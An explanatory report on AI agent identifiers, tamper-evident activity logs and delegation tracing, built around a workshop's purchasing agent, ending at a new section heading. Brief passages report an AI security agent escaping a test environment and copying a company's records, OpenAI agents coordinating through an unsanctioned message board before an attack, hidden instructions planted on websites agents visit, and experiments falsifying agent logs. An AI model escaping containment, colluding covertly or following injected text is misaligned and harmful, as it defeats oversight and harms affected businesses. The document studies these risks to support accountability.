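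Infoblox and GoDaddy (2026) argue that no vendor or small group of vendors should control how agents get their names. This is sensible, but both companies have a commercial interest in domain names being used for this purpose. CircleID's *Every Agent Needs a Name*, a November 2026 blog post by Alan Wallace, describes a rival design called DNSid, in which the owner publishes a single signed record in the domain name system. The Agent Name Service became a Linux Foundation project that month with eleven named backers. Wallace notes that a security review in June had found only mock cryptography in the service's reference implementation. In either design, a name would most naturally refer to an agent product or one version of it, which is closer to the part before the colon than to the part after it.

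Singapore's government is testing the approach through its Infocomm Media Development Authority, which is working with GoDaddy, Infoblox, Cloudflare and Google. In October 2026 the four companies demonstrated a "Chain of Trust" design for verifying agents' identities during transactions across independent platforms, according to Biometric Update's *Singapore explores internet domain system to identify and track AI agents*. On 4 November Tin Pei Ling, a member of parliament, proposed a national registry in which anyone could look up an agent's identity and what it is authorised to do, much as the Singpass system does for people.

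The government has not agreed to build a national registry of AI agents. Jasmin Lau, the minister who replied, said the work with industry would inform an assessment of whether the country needs one, according to The Straits Times' *S’pore exploring adapting web domain name system to track AI agents*. The only registry under construction is an internal one that will help public agencies track their own agents and the officers responsible for them. Singapore's framework for agentic AI is guidance. In a parliamentary question that the digital ministry answered in May (MDDI, 2026), MP Sylvia Lim described it as a voluntary code without explicit disclosure requirements.

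Work in the United States is less advanced. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is still considering a framework for "cryptographically verifiable digital passports", according to the Business Times column *AI agents, we’re going to need to see some ID*. Doug Cossa, chief information officer of the US intelligence community, said in August that agencies had no unified identity system for their own AI agents and that his office planned to start testing tools in the autumn, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026).

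Article 50(1) of the EU's AI Act is a binding rule that people must be told when they are dealing with AI, but it does not require an identifier for each agent instance. The rule was originally due to apply from August 2026. It covers only systems that interact directly with people, except where the use of AI is obvious, and one sentence at the start of a chat is enough to comply. When the workshop's agent fills in a web form that nobody reads until the varnish ships, it is doubtful whether it interacts directly with a person. Chan and colleagues suggest in the infrastructure paper that identifiers could become part of how companies meet this duty.

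### How IDs fail

The more reliable an ID looks, the more reason someone has to steal it. A thief who has the software firm's secret key can sign orders that appear to come from the workshop and pass every check. Chan and colleagues worry that people will then accuse innocent users, who may lack the money or expertise to show that the ID system is at fault. The workshop's owner would be in that position, facing a supplier with forty apparently genuine orders. Chan and colleagues therefore want everyone who can see an ID to learn when it has been compromised, and they advise investigators not to treat an ID as the sole or conclusive evidence.

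Lending an ID is harder to prevent than theft because the owner consents. A user can let someone else's agent act under his ID, or use his own well-regarded agent to buy goods for someone else. Chan and colleagues compare this with adults who buy alcohol for minors. The risk of lasting damage to an ID's reputation may deter some lenders, but only if the ID is kept long enough to build a reputation worth protecting.

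An accurate ID also helps attackers choose targets. If agents' activity records leak, an attacker can see which agents handle valuable business and which websites they visit most, then plant hidden instructions on those sites. The workshop's agent visits the same few suppliers' websites every week, so an attacker would need little planning.

Attributes go out of date. OpenAI released several new versions of GPT-4 after its launch in 2023, but as of April 2024 it had not updated the system card. A certificate for a running agent goes out of date faster, because each new page or message the agent reads can change what it does next. Chan and colleagues propose regular audits, and certificates can carry expiry dates, as the example above does. A log like GoDaddy's would show whether a registration is still current, but not whether the description is still true.

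Some agents will carry no ID. On 30 October 2026 an intruder copied records in bulk from an internal tool at WorkOS, a company that sells login software. Wallace reports that the intruder was an AI security agent that had escaped from a researcher's test environment, and that WorkOS learned whose it was only when the researcher read its public notice and came forward. An identifier in the agent's requests might have led WorkOS to him sooner. But an agent that can escape its test environment may also end up running without the software that attaches its ID. People who run agents on their own machines also have no deployer to issue IDs. Chan and colleagues suggest a free automated service for them, modelled on Let's Encrypt, which issues security certificates to websites.

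Finally, the recipient may not check the agent's ID. Internet users often ignore warnings about untrustworthy websites, and a supplier's sales clerk is unlikely to open a system card before shipping varnish. Browsers check website certificates automatically and warn users when one is invalid, and software could check agents' IDs in the same way. This approach suits the signature, which is either valid or not, better than the attributes. Nobody has established what test result or incident count should lead a supplier to refuse an order, and even specialists find it hard to tell whether an evaluation predicts how a system will behave in ordinary use.

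## Records of agent activity

An identifier can lead the varnish supplier to the software firm behind the forty orders, but it does not show how the orders came about. That takes a record, or log, of the agent's inputs, outputs and tool calls. Several companies can keep such logs, and each sees a different part of the same order.

### One order seen from three sides

Suppose the workshop's agent buys ten tins of varnish for £480. The agent's software reads the stock list and the supplier's price page and sends both to the model, which returns a proposed order. The software checks the order against the owner's £500 approval limit, submits the supplier's form and receives a confirmation page.

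| Company | What it can record | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The text sent to the model (instructions, stock list, price page) and the model's reply | Whether the software submitted the order as proposed; the confirmation page, if the agent's work ended there |
| Software firm (the deployer) | All of the above, plus the approval check, the form as sent and the page that came back | What the supplier did with the order; whether the stock list was right |
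| Supplier's site | Pages requested, times, network address, account name, completed form | The owner's instructions, the stock list, the approval limit, orders to other suppliers |

Each company could keep these records, but Chan and colleagues note in their 2024 visibility paper that a deployer may choose not to store what passes through its systems, out of respect for users' privacy. They also note that some cloud companies sell access to language models without logging, though Google's version at that time still kept logs for 72 hours. If the supplier complains after a week, the model provider may have no logs left to check.

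No record shows what the owner meant by "keep varnish in stock", or whether he would have wanted ten more tins while the last ten were still on the van. The model turned the stock list into an order through internal calculations, and nobody can yet reliably read its reasons from them. If the order had needed approval, the firm's log would show a click from the owner's account but not whether he had read the order. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) lists what an approver understood among the things that cannot be established even when every record is present.

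### Monitoring that stores nothing

Real-time monitoring can block an action as it happens without keeping a log. Chan and colleagues compare it to a filter in a messaging app, which can delete a harmful message on arrival without saving the conversation. The software firm could block any fourth order to the same supplier within an hour. The varnish supplier would then have received three orders instead of forty, and the firm would have needed to store only a running count. The firm could also pause the agent until the owner confirmed, as banks suspend an account when they suspect fraud.

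This works for rules that can be written beforehand, such as spending caps or forbidden tools. It cannot catch a problem that nobody has thought of, or one that becomes visible only later. A firm that stores nothing also cannot explain the three orders that got through, or find out how often its rule blocked a legitimate one. People who study logs can discover new kinds of misbehaviour and write rules to prevent it.

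### What to capture, and in how much detail

Most agent software already records something. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, propose eight fields for each action. For the varnish order they might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Proposed action | Order 10 tins at £48 each |
| Rule check | Below the £500 limit, version 3 of the rule; allowed |
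| Human approval | None requested |
| Execution | Form submitted: 10 tins, £480 |
| Effect | Supplier's confirmation number |
| Sources used | Fingerprints of the stock list and the price page |
| Software versions | Agent 4.1, browser tool 2.0 |
| Delegation | No other agent involved |

Recording proposals separately from executions can settle who was at fault. If the model proposed one order and the firm's software submitted it forty times after a network error, the log will contain one proposal and forty executions. An investigator would need both records, because the proposals alone wouldn't show the duplicate orders and the submitted forms alone would suggest that the agent had chosen to place all forty.

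The parameters of an action matter as much as the action itself. Zhao points out that a current Internet Engineering Task Force draft on how agents prove what they may do sets seven minimum fields for audit records. These include the action requested but not the parameters that determine its effect, such as an email's recipient. A purchasing log with only those fields could contain "order submitted" forty times without a quantity or a price.

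Changes to the agent's memory also belong in the log. If the agent noted on Monday that "varnish deliveries often fail, order again", an overseer needs to see that note to understand Tuesday's orders. Chan and colleagues list memory management, tool use and the model's reasoning among the kinds of activity a log could cover.

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of tracing systems, describes levels of detail from a whole run down to single tokens, the fragments of words that a model processes. It associates the coarse level with general audits and the level of tool calls and parameters with enforcing safety rules. Chan and colleagues would let the detail depend on the risk. An agent in a dangerous setting might have to record everything, while summaries or samples could be enough elsewhere. For the workshop, recording tool calls with their parameters seems about right, since a bad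 order would only waste some varnish and lead to an awkward phone call.

The structure of activity records affects whether anyone can use them. In a test on synthetic data, Bindschaedler and colleagues searched for every entry that involved a particular safety check. A query on structured fields returned only relevant entries, while only about one in 77 results from a plain text search was relevant.

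### Making later changes detectable

The software firm keeps the most complete log but also has the most to lose from what it records. If the log shows that nobody approved the forty orders, the firm may want to edit it.

A hash chain makes such edits detectable. A hash function turns any text into a short code, and changing one character changes the code. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a simple version, in which each entry contains the previous entry's code and the first entry contains the fixed word GENESIS. The software computes each entry's code from its content and the previous code. The codes below are invented, and real ones are much longer.

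| Entry | Content | Previous code | Own code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:00 Read stock list: 2 tins of varnish | GENESIS | a41f |
| 2 | 09:01 Approval check: £480, none requested | a41f | 7c09 |
| 3 | 09:02 Submitted order: 10 tins, £480 | 7c09 | e2b6 |

If the firm changes entry 2 to read "owner approved", an auditor who recalculates its code gets 51d3 instead of 7c09 and detects the edit. If the firm also replaces the stored code with 51d3, entry 3 still contains 7c09 and no longer matches. The firm can then recompute entry 3 so that the whole chain passes the check. The chain now ends in 9f80 instead of e2b6, but only someone who kept a copy of e2b6 will notice. Deleting entry 3 also leaves a valid chain of two entries.

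The protection therefore depends on keeping a copy of the latest code outside the firm's control. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes a system for controlling what agents may do, suggests a public log or storage that cannot be overwritten. Bindschaedler and colleagues publish codes on a public blockchain, at a measured cost of $2.30 per 100,000 recorded actions. They consider this worthwhile mainly when the parties to a dispute have not agreed beforehand on a neutral third party. For the workshop, a daily email from the firm with the latest code would probably be enough.

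Few systems offer even this. The survey found no mention of such protection in the descriptions of the tracing systems it compared. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to audit the source code of sixteen frameworks for building agents, and found that none kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. A model from another company agreed with fifteen of the sixteen verdicts.

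### A sealed record can still be false

A hash chain can reveal later changes to a log, but not whether the entries were true when the software wrote them. Dai and colleagues added one to a coding agent called aider, then made the agent's software falsify its log as it ran. In 14 runs the software left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The chain passed its check in all 28 runs.

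Gaps also occur without sabotage. SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, accepts one tool call at a time. When the model sent several at once, the software rejected the reply and requested a single call, but logged neither the reply nor the rejection. Faults of this general kind affected 19 of 28 unmodified runs in one set, and the logs looked normal.

Careful reading did not reliably distinguish altered records from clean ones. When Dai and colleagues altered one item in each of 115 records, one AI reader flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the clean ones. Another flagged 85% of the altered records, but also 42% of the clean ones. Human readers, deciding by majority of three, flagged 37% of the altered records and 10% of the clean ones.

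The method that worked compared the first record with a second one from a separate program, which logged the traffic between the agent's software and the model and the processes that the software started. An item only in the second record is an omission from the first, and an item only in the first is probably an invention. With the rules of comparison fixed beforehand, this method caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarm on 84 clean records. The model provider's stored copies of all 708 model calls also matched the second record exactly.

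The tests covered five coding agents on tasks of at most seven minutes, so the rates may not carry over to an agent that shops for months. But the principle of comparing records kept by different parties does not depend on the task, and several parties already keep records in the workshop's case. If the software firm's log contains 38 varnish orders and the supplier received 40, two are missing from the log, and the model provider's copies may show whether the model proposed them. A no-logging service would not keep these copies, which the firm cannot edit, and its privacy-minded customers may not have considered that drawback.

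A system other than the agent also needs to record approvals. Zhao describes an invented case in which a company claims that a person approves every external email its agent sends. For one email, the agent's log shows a confirmation in the chat window and the mail server shows delivery, but the separate server that issues permissions has no record of a permission for that recipient and attachment. If the permission server's log is complete, that one email disproves the claim as Zhao defines it. The workshop's approvals would be stronger evidence if a separate system recorded them and tied each one to the supplier, quantity and price.

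### Whether reasoning text is evidence

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and agent software can store it, but specialists disagree about whether it should. Bindschaedler and colleagues record only the action the model proposed, because reasoning text varies between models and versions, may reveal private information or trade secrets, and may fall under a contract with the model provider that forbids logging it.

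Suppose an agent's log contains the sentence "varnish is at zero, so I will order ten tins". At best, the log proves that the model wrote this, not that an empty shelf caused the order, because a model can give a plausible explanation for a choice that had another cause. An investigator can check the stock list that the agent read. If the list shows zero, the explanation is believable, but the list is better evidence than the sentence. If it shows twelve tins, the sentence is wrong but still useful, because it suggests that the agent misread the list.

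An omission from the agent's reasoning text proves even less. The supplier's price page could have contained a hidden instruction to buy more even if the reasoning text never mentions it, so the investigator needs the page itself. He could then run the agent several times with and without the hidden text and compare the orders, which would directly test whether the text affected them. He can do this only if the log kept the agent's full inputs, including the page's content, and the provider still offers the same version of the model.

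Some evidence suggests that readers trust an agent's own words too much. Dai and colleagues asked three AI readers to mark which of their quotations from a log rested on something other than the agent's account. The readers overstated that share by 18, 46 and 55 percentage points. When the researchers planted an invented sentence in 14 logs and asked one reader simply what had happened, it repeated the sentence as the agent's report every time. Reasoning text therefore seems worth keeping as a source of leads where contracts and privacy allow, labelled as the model's own words.

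### How long to keep records

The supplier's complaint about forty orders will arrive within days. Bias in a hiring agent, or an agent's slight preference for suppliers with ties to its developer, takes much longer to notice. Chan and colleagues conclude that logs may have to be kept long after the agent that produced them is gone.

A user can replace one agent with another that has the same instructions and memory. If a workshop's purchasing agent gets a new session and identifier every working morning, a year of purchases is spread across about 250 short logs, none of which shows a pattern. Someone has to join the logs to see any pattern, which is easy if each log includes the previous session's identifier and may be impossible otherwise.

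Storage is the smaller part of the overhead. The system by Bindschaedler and colleagues adds 512 bytes per action. An agent that takes 1,000 actions a day would add about 190 megabytes a year, or around 18 gigabytes even with 50 kilobytes of web page text per action. In tests by Dai and colleagues, the separate record used to check a log needed 1.08 times as much space as the log, or 2.78 times as they actually stored it.

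The longer records are kept, the more they reveal. Three years of the workshop's orders show what it pays, when it is short of cash and which supplier it is about to drop. A medical agent's log would reveal patients' histories in the same detail. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026) reports on a meeting of thirty experts, who saw a paradox in that the logging that makes agents accountable may itself be surveillance. Their suggestions include retention rules that treat routine data differently from evidence. The software firm might delete page text after a month, keep the structured fields longer, and preserve everything about an order once someone disputes it.

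Nobody knows in advance which details will matter, so trimming records this way can remove evidence that an investigator later needs. To show that an agent favours certain suppliers, for example, an investigator needs the offers it turned down, which a log of only completed orders would not contain.

*aiAuthZ* describes a hash chain that covers fingerprints of the recorded content, so an operator can erase the encrypted content and the chain still passes its check. The chain also includes an entry for the erasure.

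### What the rules require

The main binding rules on logging are in the EU's AI Act and apply only to systems it classes as high-risk. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically over their lifetime. Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, particularly on data protection, provides otherwise. The Act uses "provider" and "deployer" differently from most papers on visibility. Its provider is the company that develops a system and puts it on the market, such as the software firm behind a hiring agent, and its deployer is the system's user, such as the employer.

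None of these duties applies yet. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 delayed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in employment and credit assessment, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, The National Law Review reports. For AI built into products covered by EU safety law, the duties now start on 2 August 2028, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas.

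A hiring agent would fall under these rules, but an agent that buys varnish almost certainly would not. Six months of records would be enough for most complaints about a single decision but too little to reveal a bias that emerges slowly, unless the employer chose to keep records for longer. Zhao adds that Article 12 does not specify which records would settle a particular claim, for example that a person approved each rejection.

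Experts from companies, governments and universities met in Singapore in May 2026 and produced ten principles, which go further on agents in particular but have no legal force. Under one of them, auditability, authorised parties must be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions, both during a task and afterwards. Developers should build logging that covers inputs, tool calls, parameters and results, as well as reasoning text, which the design by Bindschaedler and colleagues leaves out. They should also let users inspect what an agent did for them. Deployers should adapt the logging to their setting and protect the logs against tampering. Where several agents work together, whoever runs the software that coordinates them is responsible for keeping their records coherent. The principle sets no retention period.

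### Traces built for debugging

Developers mostly design logs to find out why a task failed. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) examines this point using 63 public documents about agents, including 46 research papers as well as technical documentation, engineering notes and governance frameworks. One researcher read each document and rated whether it showed a given function clearly, partially, unclearly or not at all.

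Of the 63 documents, 37 clearly showed logs or other traces of the agent's activity. Only six made clear when a check would interrupt the agent before a consequential action. Two showed how to undo or repair an action's effects, and one, about the design of AI systems in general, showed how an affected person could challenge the action.

Shi and DiFranzo give examples of what traces omit:

- A tool history may show that an agent sent a message, without the request that authorised the recipient, the policy that permitted it, whether it contained private data, or who can retract it.
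- A code repository may preserve every edit but not why a shared file fell within the agent's task.
- A booking log may contain the call that bought a ticket, though the traveller never saw the final fare or the cancellation terms.

The counts are tentative because Shi and DiFranzo chose documents that described how an agent acts through tools, which favours traces over complaint procedures, and no second person has independently checked the ratings. Companies may also have controls that they do not publish. The examples are Shi and DiFranzo's interpretations, and the two did not count how many logs lacked each field. Still, the omissions are easy to find elsewhere. Even the eight-field record of the varnish order has no field for the owner's original request or for the name of anyone at the firm who can cancel the order.

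## Tracing work passed to other agents and subagents

A log covers what one company's software did, but an agent can pass work to agents that belong to someone else. Suppose the workshop's purchasing agent starts a timber subagent on one model provider's platform and a varnish subagent on another's. The varnish supplier has stopped delivering, so the varnish subagent hires a freight company's agent. That agent starts a booking subagent, which reserves a refrigerated lorry on a haulier's website for a non-refundable £900. The owner wanted ten tins of varnish, which a small van could have carried.

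By then the job has passed from the owner to the purchasing agent, the varnish subagent, the freight agent, the booking subagent and finally the haulier's site. The haulier has dealt only with the booking subagent, so it has the freight company's account name and nothing that leads to the workshop. The owner has a bill but cannot tell which of the four agents changed the request from a van to a refrigerated lorry.

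Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, a draft submitted to the IETF, illustrate the same problem with a plane ticket. A user asks for a cheap flight, his agent contacts a booking agency's agent, that agent contacts an airline's, and he ends up with a business-class seat that he cannot cancel. To demand a refund, he has to know which of the three agents went wrong. Each company could look up its own part of the transaction, but joining the parts requires a link that is preserved through every handover. The proposed links are references between IDs, delegation credentials and trace numbers.

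### References between IDs

The varnish subagent's ID would contain the purchasing agent's identifier, `stockbuyer-4.1:8c27e9`, in its "started by" field, and the purchasing agent's ID would list both subagents. Chan and colleagues call these ancestor and descendant links. They suggest that adding these links would be a simple way to find out whether IDs for single instances are useful.

In the scam-call scenario, several deployers run the subagents, and the telephone company stores each subagent's ID with its record of the call. When victims complain, the police take the IDs to the deployers, perhaps with a warrant for their logs, and follow the links back to the first agent and its user.

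A link between agents is only a claim by whoever issued the ID, and a valid signature does not prove that it is true. A fraudster could list the workshop's agent as the ancestor of his own subagent to borrow its good record. An investigator could detect this by checking the workshop agent's ID, which does not list the subagent as a descendant. The check works only if both agents' deployers issue IDs, exchange identifiers and respond to investigators. Chan and colleagues concede that users can choose deployers that issue no IDs, or run the agents themselves. As a possible remedy, they suggest that the telephone company could require an ID before it provides a line.

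Ancestor links work less well for hired agents. The freight company's agent was running before the varnish subagent found it, and it may serve two hundred customers at once, so it has no single ancestor. Unless the freight company starts a new instance for each job, an overseer cannot tell from the ID which customer a booking is for.

### Delegation credentials

A delegation credential avoids that difficulty because it is tied to a job rather than an agent. Such credentials are usually based on OAuth, the standard that lets one app use your account with another without learning your password. A server issues the app a token, a piece of data that shows what the app may do and until when. Token exchange, a 2020 extension of OAuth, lets an agent trade its token for a new one suited to the next step. The new token can contain a nested list of the parties that have acted so far.

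In the workshop's case, the permissions might shrink like this:

| Hand-over | What the recipient may do |
|---|---|
| Owner to purchasing agent | Buy timber, screws and varnish and have them delivered, up to £1,500 a month |
| Purchasing agent to varnish subagent | Buy ten tins of varnish and have them delivered, up to £540, today only |
| Varnish subagent to freight agent | Arrange one delivery, up to £60 |
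| Freight agent to booking subagent | Reserve one van, up to £60, within the hour |

A haulier's site that checked the last token would refuse the £900 booking. Links between IDs cannot block a booking, since they only help people work out afterwards what happened. A valid chain of credentials shows that each party received its authority from the one before and stayed within it, but not that the job was sensible, so a £60 van booked for the wrong day would pass every check.

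The haulier may be unable to verify the chain, though. According to the IETF's *Cross-Org Agent Delegation* (2026), another draft, existing tokens typically carry a set of permissions fixed when they are issued. Each step should only be able to narrow the authority, but in practice this often depends on the policy of the server that issued the token, and an outside service cannot confirm it from the token alone. The haulier would also be relying on a server chosen by a software firm it has never dealt with, generally without any agreement between the two.

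In the sample records in Kühlewind and Birkholz's draft, an agent whose token lets it write to a calendar gives a subagent permission to send email. The example is probably accidental, but it is the sort of thing a checker would need to catch. The agent could have had a second token that covered email, but the samples do not include one.

Delegation credentials therefore require every step to have a server that will exchange tokens with the next, and the last service has to check what it receives. Sweeney (2026), an engineer replying to the proposal on an IETF mailing list, asked for guidance on what happens when some steps use cookies, API keys or a company's own session tokens instead of OAuth. A step handled by a haulier with an ordinary customer login would be one example.

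Some proposals secure the start of the chain. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) groups a 2025 proposal by South and others with schemes that attest who deployed which code. Such an attestation could establish whose agent began the job, but the haulier also needs to know what the agent it is dealing with may book.

### Trace numbers

Software companies already follow a request through their own systems by giving it a number that each program copies into its logs. The web standards body W3C publishes a common format for this, Trace Context. Kühlewind and Birkholz propose extending the practice across companies. The purchasing agent's software would create a number when the job began, and every later party would copy it into its own records and into the header of its next request, together with a reference to the previous event.

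An investigator could then collect all the records with that number and put them in order. The draft proposes four types of record. Interaction records hold what the user asked for or approved, and action records hold what happened when an action took effect. Delegation records show who gave authority to whom and within what limits, and authorisation transition records show how permissions changed. With all four, the owner could find the hand-over at which "one van" became "one refrigerated lorry".

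The number proves little, since anyone who has seen it can copy it into an unrelated request. Kühlewind and Birkholz therefore want each party to record its own actions, so that the haulier's account of the booking comes from the haulier and the investigator need not trust the agent. Parties can also sign their records and register them in a log that nobody can rewrite. Kühlewind and Birkholz admit that this does not help if a service refuses to record what happened, or if all the operators collude.

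Trace numbers require less of each participant than credentials do. The freight company only has to copy a string and keep records, without accepting anyone else's authority. But every participant has to do this, because if one company drops the number, the work of everyone after it can't be linked to the earlier work.

### How quickly a chain breaks

Suppose that each hand-over keeps its link with probability 0.95, a number invented for illustration, and that failures are independent. The chance that all five links in the lorry case survive is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. With ten hand-overs it falls to about 60%. To trace 95% of five-step chains from end to end, each link would have to hold about 99% of the time.

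The assumption that links fail independently is also doubtful, though the total is not very sensitive to it. If five links each failed on 5% of jobs and no two failures fell on the same job, 75% of jobs would be traceable. If the failures always fell on the same jobs, 95% would be traceable. Any other pattern gives a figure in between.

The set of people whose jobs go untraced changes a great deal. A provider that ignores links will lose them on every job it handles, and a fraudster can seek out that provider. His chains would almost never be traceable, however high the average rate of tracing was.

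Recording each hand-over at both ends makes it more likely that the work can be traced. With an ancestor link in the subagent's ID and a matching descendant link in the parent's, an investigator loses the connection only if both links are missing. If each is missing 5% of the time, independently, both are missing in about one of every 400 hand-overs, and a chain of five hand-overs can be traced in full almost 99% of the time. The gain is smaller if one company keeps both records and loses them together.

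### Why links go missing

Users sometimes remove links, for example by copying an old conversation into a new session. The new session isn't connected to the old one's record, and neither are any agents it starts. If a user copies the purchasing agent's whole context into a new session before the varnish subagent exists, the subagent's ancestor link will be accurate but will lead to an agent that appears to have no history.

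Other links never existed because the companies involved do not exchange them. The second model provider receives requests from the software firm's account, and nothing in them shows that they belong to a job that began on the first provider's platform. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for Australia's industry department, distinguish three settings that help to show who could fix this. Where one organisation governs every agent, it can require the links. Where several organisations share an environment under agreed rules, those rules can require them. On the open internet, no central authority exists to do so. The lorry booking starts in the first setting, inside the software firm, and ends on the open internet.

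Shared keys cause a subtler failure, because they link an action to several possible sources. If the purchasing agent gives ten subagents its own API key, a supplier cannot tell which of them placed an order, and revoking the key stops all ten. Cloudflare illustrates the problem with Ezra, a personal assistant who runs errands for four clients. According to Biometric Update's *Cloudflare, Tools for Humanity propose identity framework for AI agent access* (2026), a store that dealt only with Ezra cannot prove which client authorised a disputed purchase. If one client uses her to guess passwords, the bank can only ban Ezra, which locks out the other three. Cloudflare has an interest in the argument because it wants websites to adopt its own delegation framework, but the example holds up regardless.

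Sometimes the shared credential is the user's own password. Amazon recently blocked Muse, Meta's shopping agent, which did not identify itself while browsing. Amazon says Muse also appeared to capture and store customers' login details. Meta replies that it keeps the details in secure storage that the model never accesses. Infosecurity Magazine's opinion piece *What Amazon's Blocking of Meta's AI Shopping Agent Reveals* argues that an agent using a person's login looks the same to the shop as the person. NIST has also seen people oversharing their credentials with agents, according to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* (2026).

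Overseers can tell subagents apart if each has its own short-lived credential. Kühlewind and Birkholz's draft requires an agent that signs its records to use a key tied to its own credential, never a long-lived shared one. By contrast, in the Chinese national system that He and colleagues describe, subagents that share their parent's connection to tools inherit the parent's link to a verified person without a separate step. The authorities could use that link to find the responsible person, but the link alone would not show which subagent had acted.

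Long-running agents can be hard to trace even when every party behaves well. A procurement agent may run for weeks, during which its owner raises its spending limit and it changes which subagents it uses. An investigator checking an order placed on Thursday has to compare it with Thursday's limit, which requires dated records of the changes as well as the original grant of authority. Chan and colleagues mention that future identifiers might refer to an instance only as it operated between two points in time, which would help here.

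Influence that passes through an agent's memory is harder to trace. If an agent notes during a varnish job that a certain haulier is reliable, and books that haulier for timber a month later, the first job has influenced the second. The two jobs have different trace numbers and nobody delegated anything, so a delegation record would not capture the influence. An ancestor link would show only that the same agent did both jobs.

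### Work on standards

In May 2026 Kühlewind asked the IETF for a session that could lead to a working group on these problems. In her request, *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, she argued that system logs, tracing tools and authorisation frameworks each capture part of what happened, but that there is no common way to connect the user's intent to the resulting action across companies. The IETF declined the request on 6 July.

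The IETF held a session on the subject at its November meeting in San Francisco, in a format engineers use to debate whether and how to take on a topic. It set aside 30 of the 90 minutes for open discussion of the scope and charter, and ruled out presentations of draft solutions. The use cases came from consumers, companies' cloud systems, and audio and text records. Kühlewind and Birkholz's draft remains an individual proposal with no formal standing.

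At the same meeting, a joint session of two IETF working groups, one on OAuth and one on identifying software across systems, discussed what an identifier should refer to. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) recounts a discussion of OAuth's client identifiers, which name the application asking for access. Engineers have not always been precise about whether these identifiers refer to a piece of software or to one running instance of it.

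Subagents make it matter whether an identifier names the software or the instance. If it names the software, every copy of the purchasing agent looks the same to the haulier. If it names the instance, the haulier may see a new client each time an agent starts a subagent. Flanagan questions whether the haulier needs to know either. She argues that knowing which software made a request reveals little about whether to allow it, and that a service can establish that an agent has authority without necessarily knowing who granted it. She seems right about the £900 lorry, since checking a spending limit would have stopped the booking. An investigator tracing a run of bad bookings would still want to know which instance made them.

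Governments face the same gap between identity and authority. In a joint webinar with the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecoms, on 11 November, Marie Eichholtzer of the World Bank rated how well existing public infrastructure can answer the questions a service should ask. Biometric Update's *Digital ID cannot yet establish what AI agents are authorized to do* reports her ratings:

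| Question | Rating |
|---|---|
| Is the person approving the action who they claim to be? | Strong |
| On whose behalf does the agent act? | Partial |
| May this person represent this company? | Weak |
| Does this particular action fall within the agent's authority? | "To be built" |

The haulier needed an answer to the last of these. Eichholtzer also listed what every grant of authority should record, including the permitted acts and their limits, whether the grant is still valid, and whether the recipient may pass the authority on. The workshop's owner never considered whether his agent could hire a freight company, so his grant would have left that last point blank.

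Partial solutions exist. Finland's Suomi.fi service lets online services check in real time whether someone may act for another person or organisation, which would help with the company question but does not cover individual bookings. The ITU has set up a focus group on identity for people and agents, with its first in-person meeting scheduled in Paris for 30 November and 1 December, but the group can only pass its reports to bodies that write standards. Biometric Update reports that NIST received about 650 responses to a February paper on agent identity and found that most of the community would rather adapt existing standards than write new ones.

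None of this work would detect agents that cooperate without a recorded hand-over, as OpenAI's agents did through an unsanctioned message board before the July attack on the AI company Hugging Face. William Zhang of the World Bank, who raised that case in the webinar, wants services to check agents' credentials and also monitor how groups of agents behave.

### What a full chain gives away

Records that let the haulier trace a job back to the workshop also reveal information about the workshop. In their draft, Kühlewind and Birkholz describe what leaks when tracing information passes from one company to another. The trace number reveals that a larger job exists and roughly how big it is. The list of actors contains the name or pseudonym of everyone who took part earlier, and the references between events show how the job was divided. A haulier who receives this information learns which software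 the workshop uses and perhaps who supplies its varnish. Kühlewind and Birkholz note that people already use such traces to profile accounts and scout out targets.

The leak can be worse for private individuals. Flanagan compares knowing that someone visited several airline websites with knowing that they asked their agent for a flight that suits a medical condition, stays under a certain price, and arrives in time for a job interview they are hiding from their current employer. No one involved in the booking needs all of these details, but a chain that preserves the user's intent at every step could let someone piece them together.

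The draft suggests some protections. Companies could use a different identifier with each service, or encrypt the chain so that only a chosen auditor can read it. They could also register only a fingerprint of a record, though this still reveals that something happened and when. The software firm could also replace the list of earlier actors with a meaningless code before the job leaves its systems, and keep the key in its own records. The haulier would then learn nothing about the workshop. An investigator could still trace the lorry to the owner, but only while the software firm keeps the key and is willing to look him up.

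## From an incident to the responsible party

A trail of records from a lorry booking back to a workshop helps only once somebody has a reason to follow it. When an agent causes harm, people first have to notice, then work out which agent acted, find the person or company behind it, stop the agent, reconstruct what happened and decide who is responsible. Identifiers help with some of these steps and activity records with others.

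| Step | In the case of the forty varnish orders | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the harm | A clerk wonders why a small workshop has ordered forty times in an hour | A person or program that looks at incoming orders |
| Tie the action to an agent | The supplier learns that one agent placed all forty orders | An instance identifier on each order |
| Tie the agent to an operator or principal | The supplier learns that the software firm runs the agent for the workshop | An identifier that leads to the firm, and the firm's customer records |
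| Stop it | The firm shuts down the agent and its subagents | An identifier for every running agent, and someone with authority to act |
| Reconstruct events | An investigator finds one proposed order and forty submitted forms | Activity records, preferably from more than one company |
| Assign responsibility | The firm's software repeated the order after a network error, so the firm pays | Those records, and a contract or law that says who bears the loss |

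The order of these steps can vary. The software firm operating an agent can shut it down without checking which customer it works for, so stopping the harm requires finding the operator but not the principal. The principal's name matters mainly when somebody wants compensation. A log helps people notice the harm only once a person or a program reads it.

### What IDs add to a scam investigation

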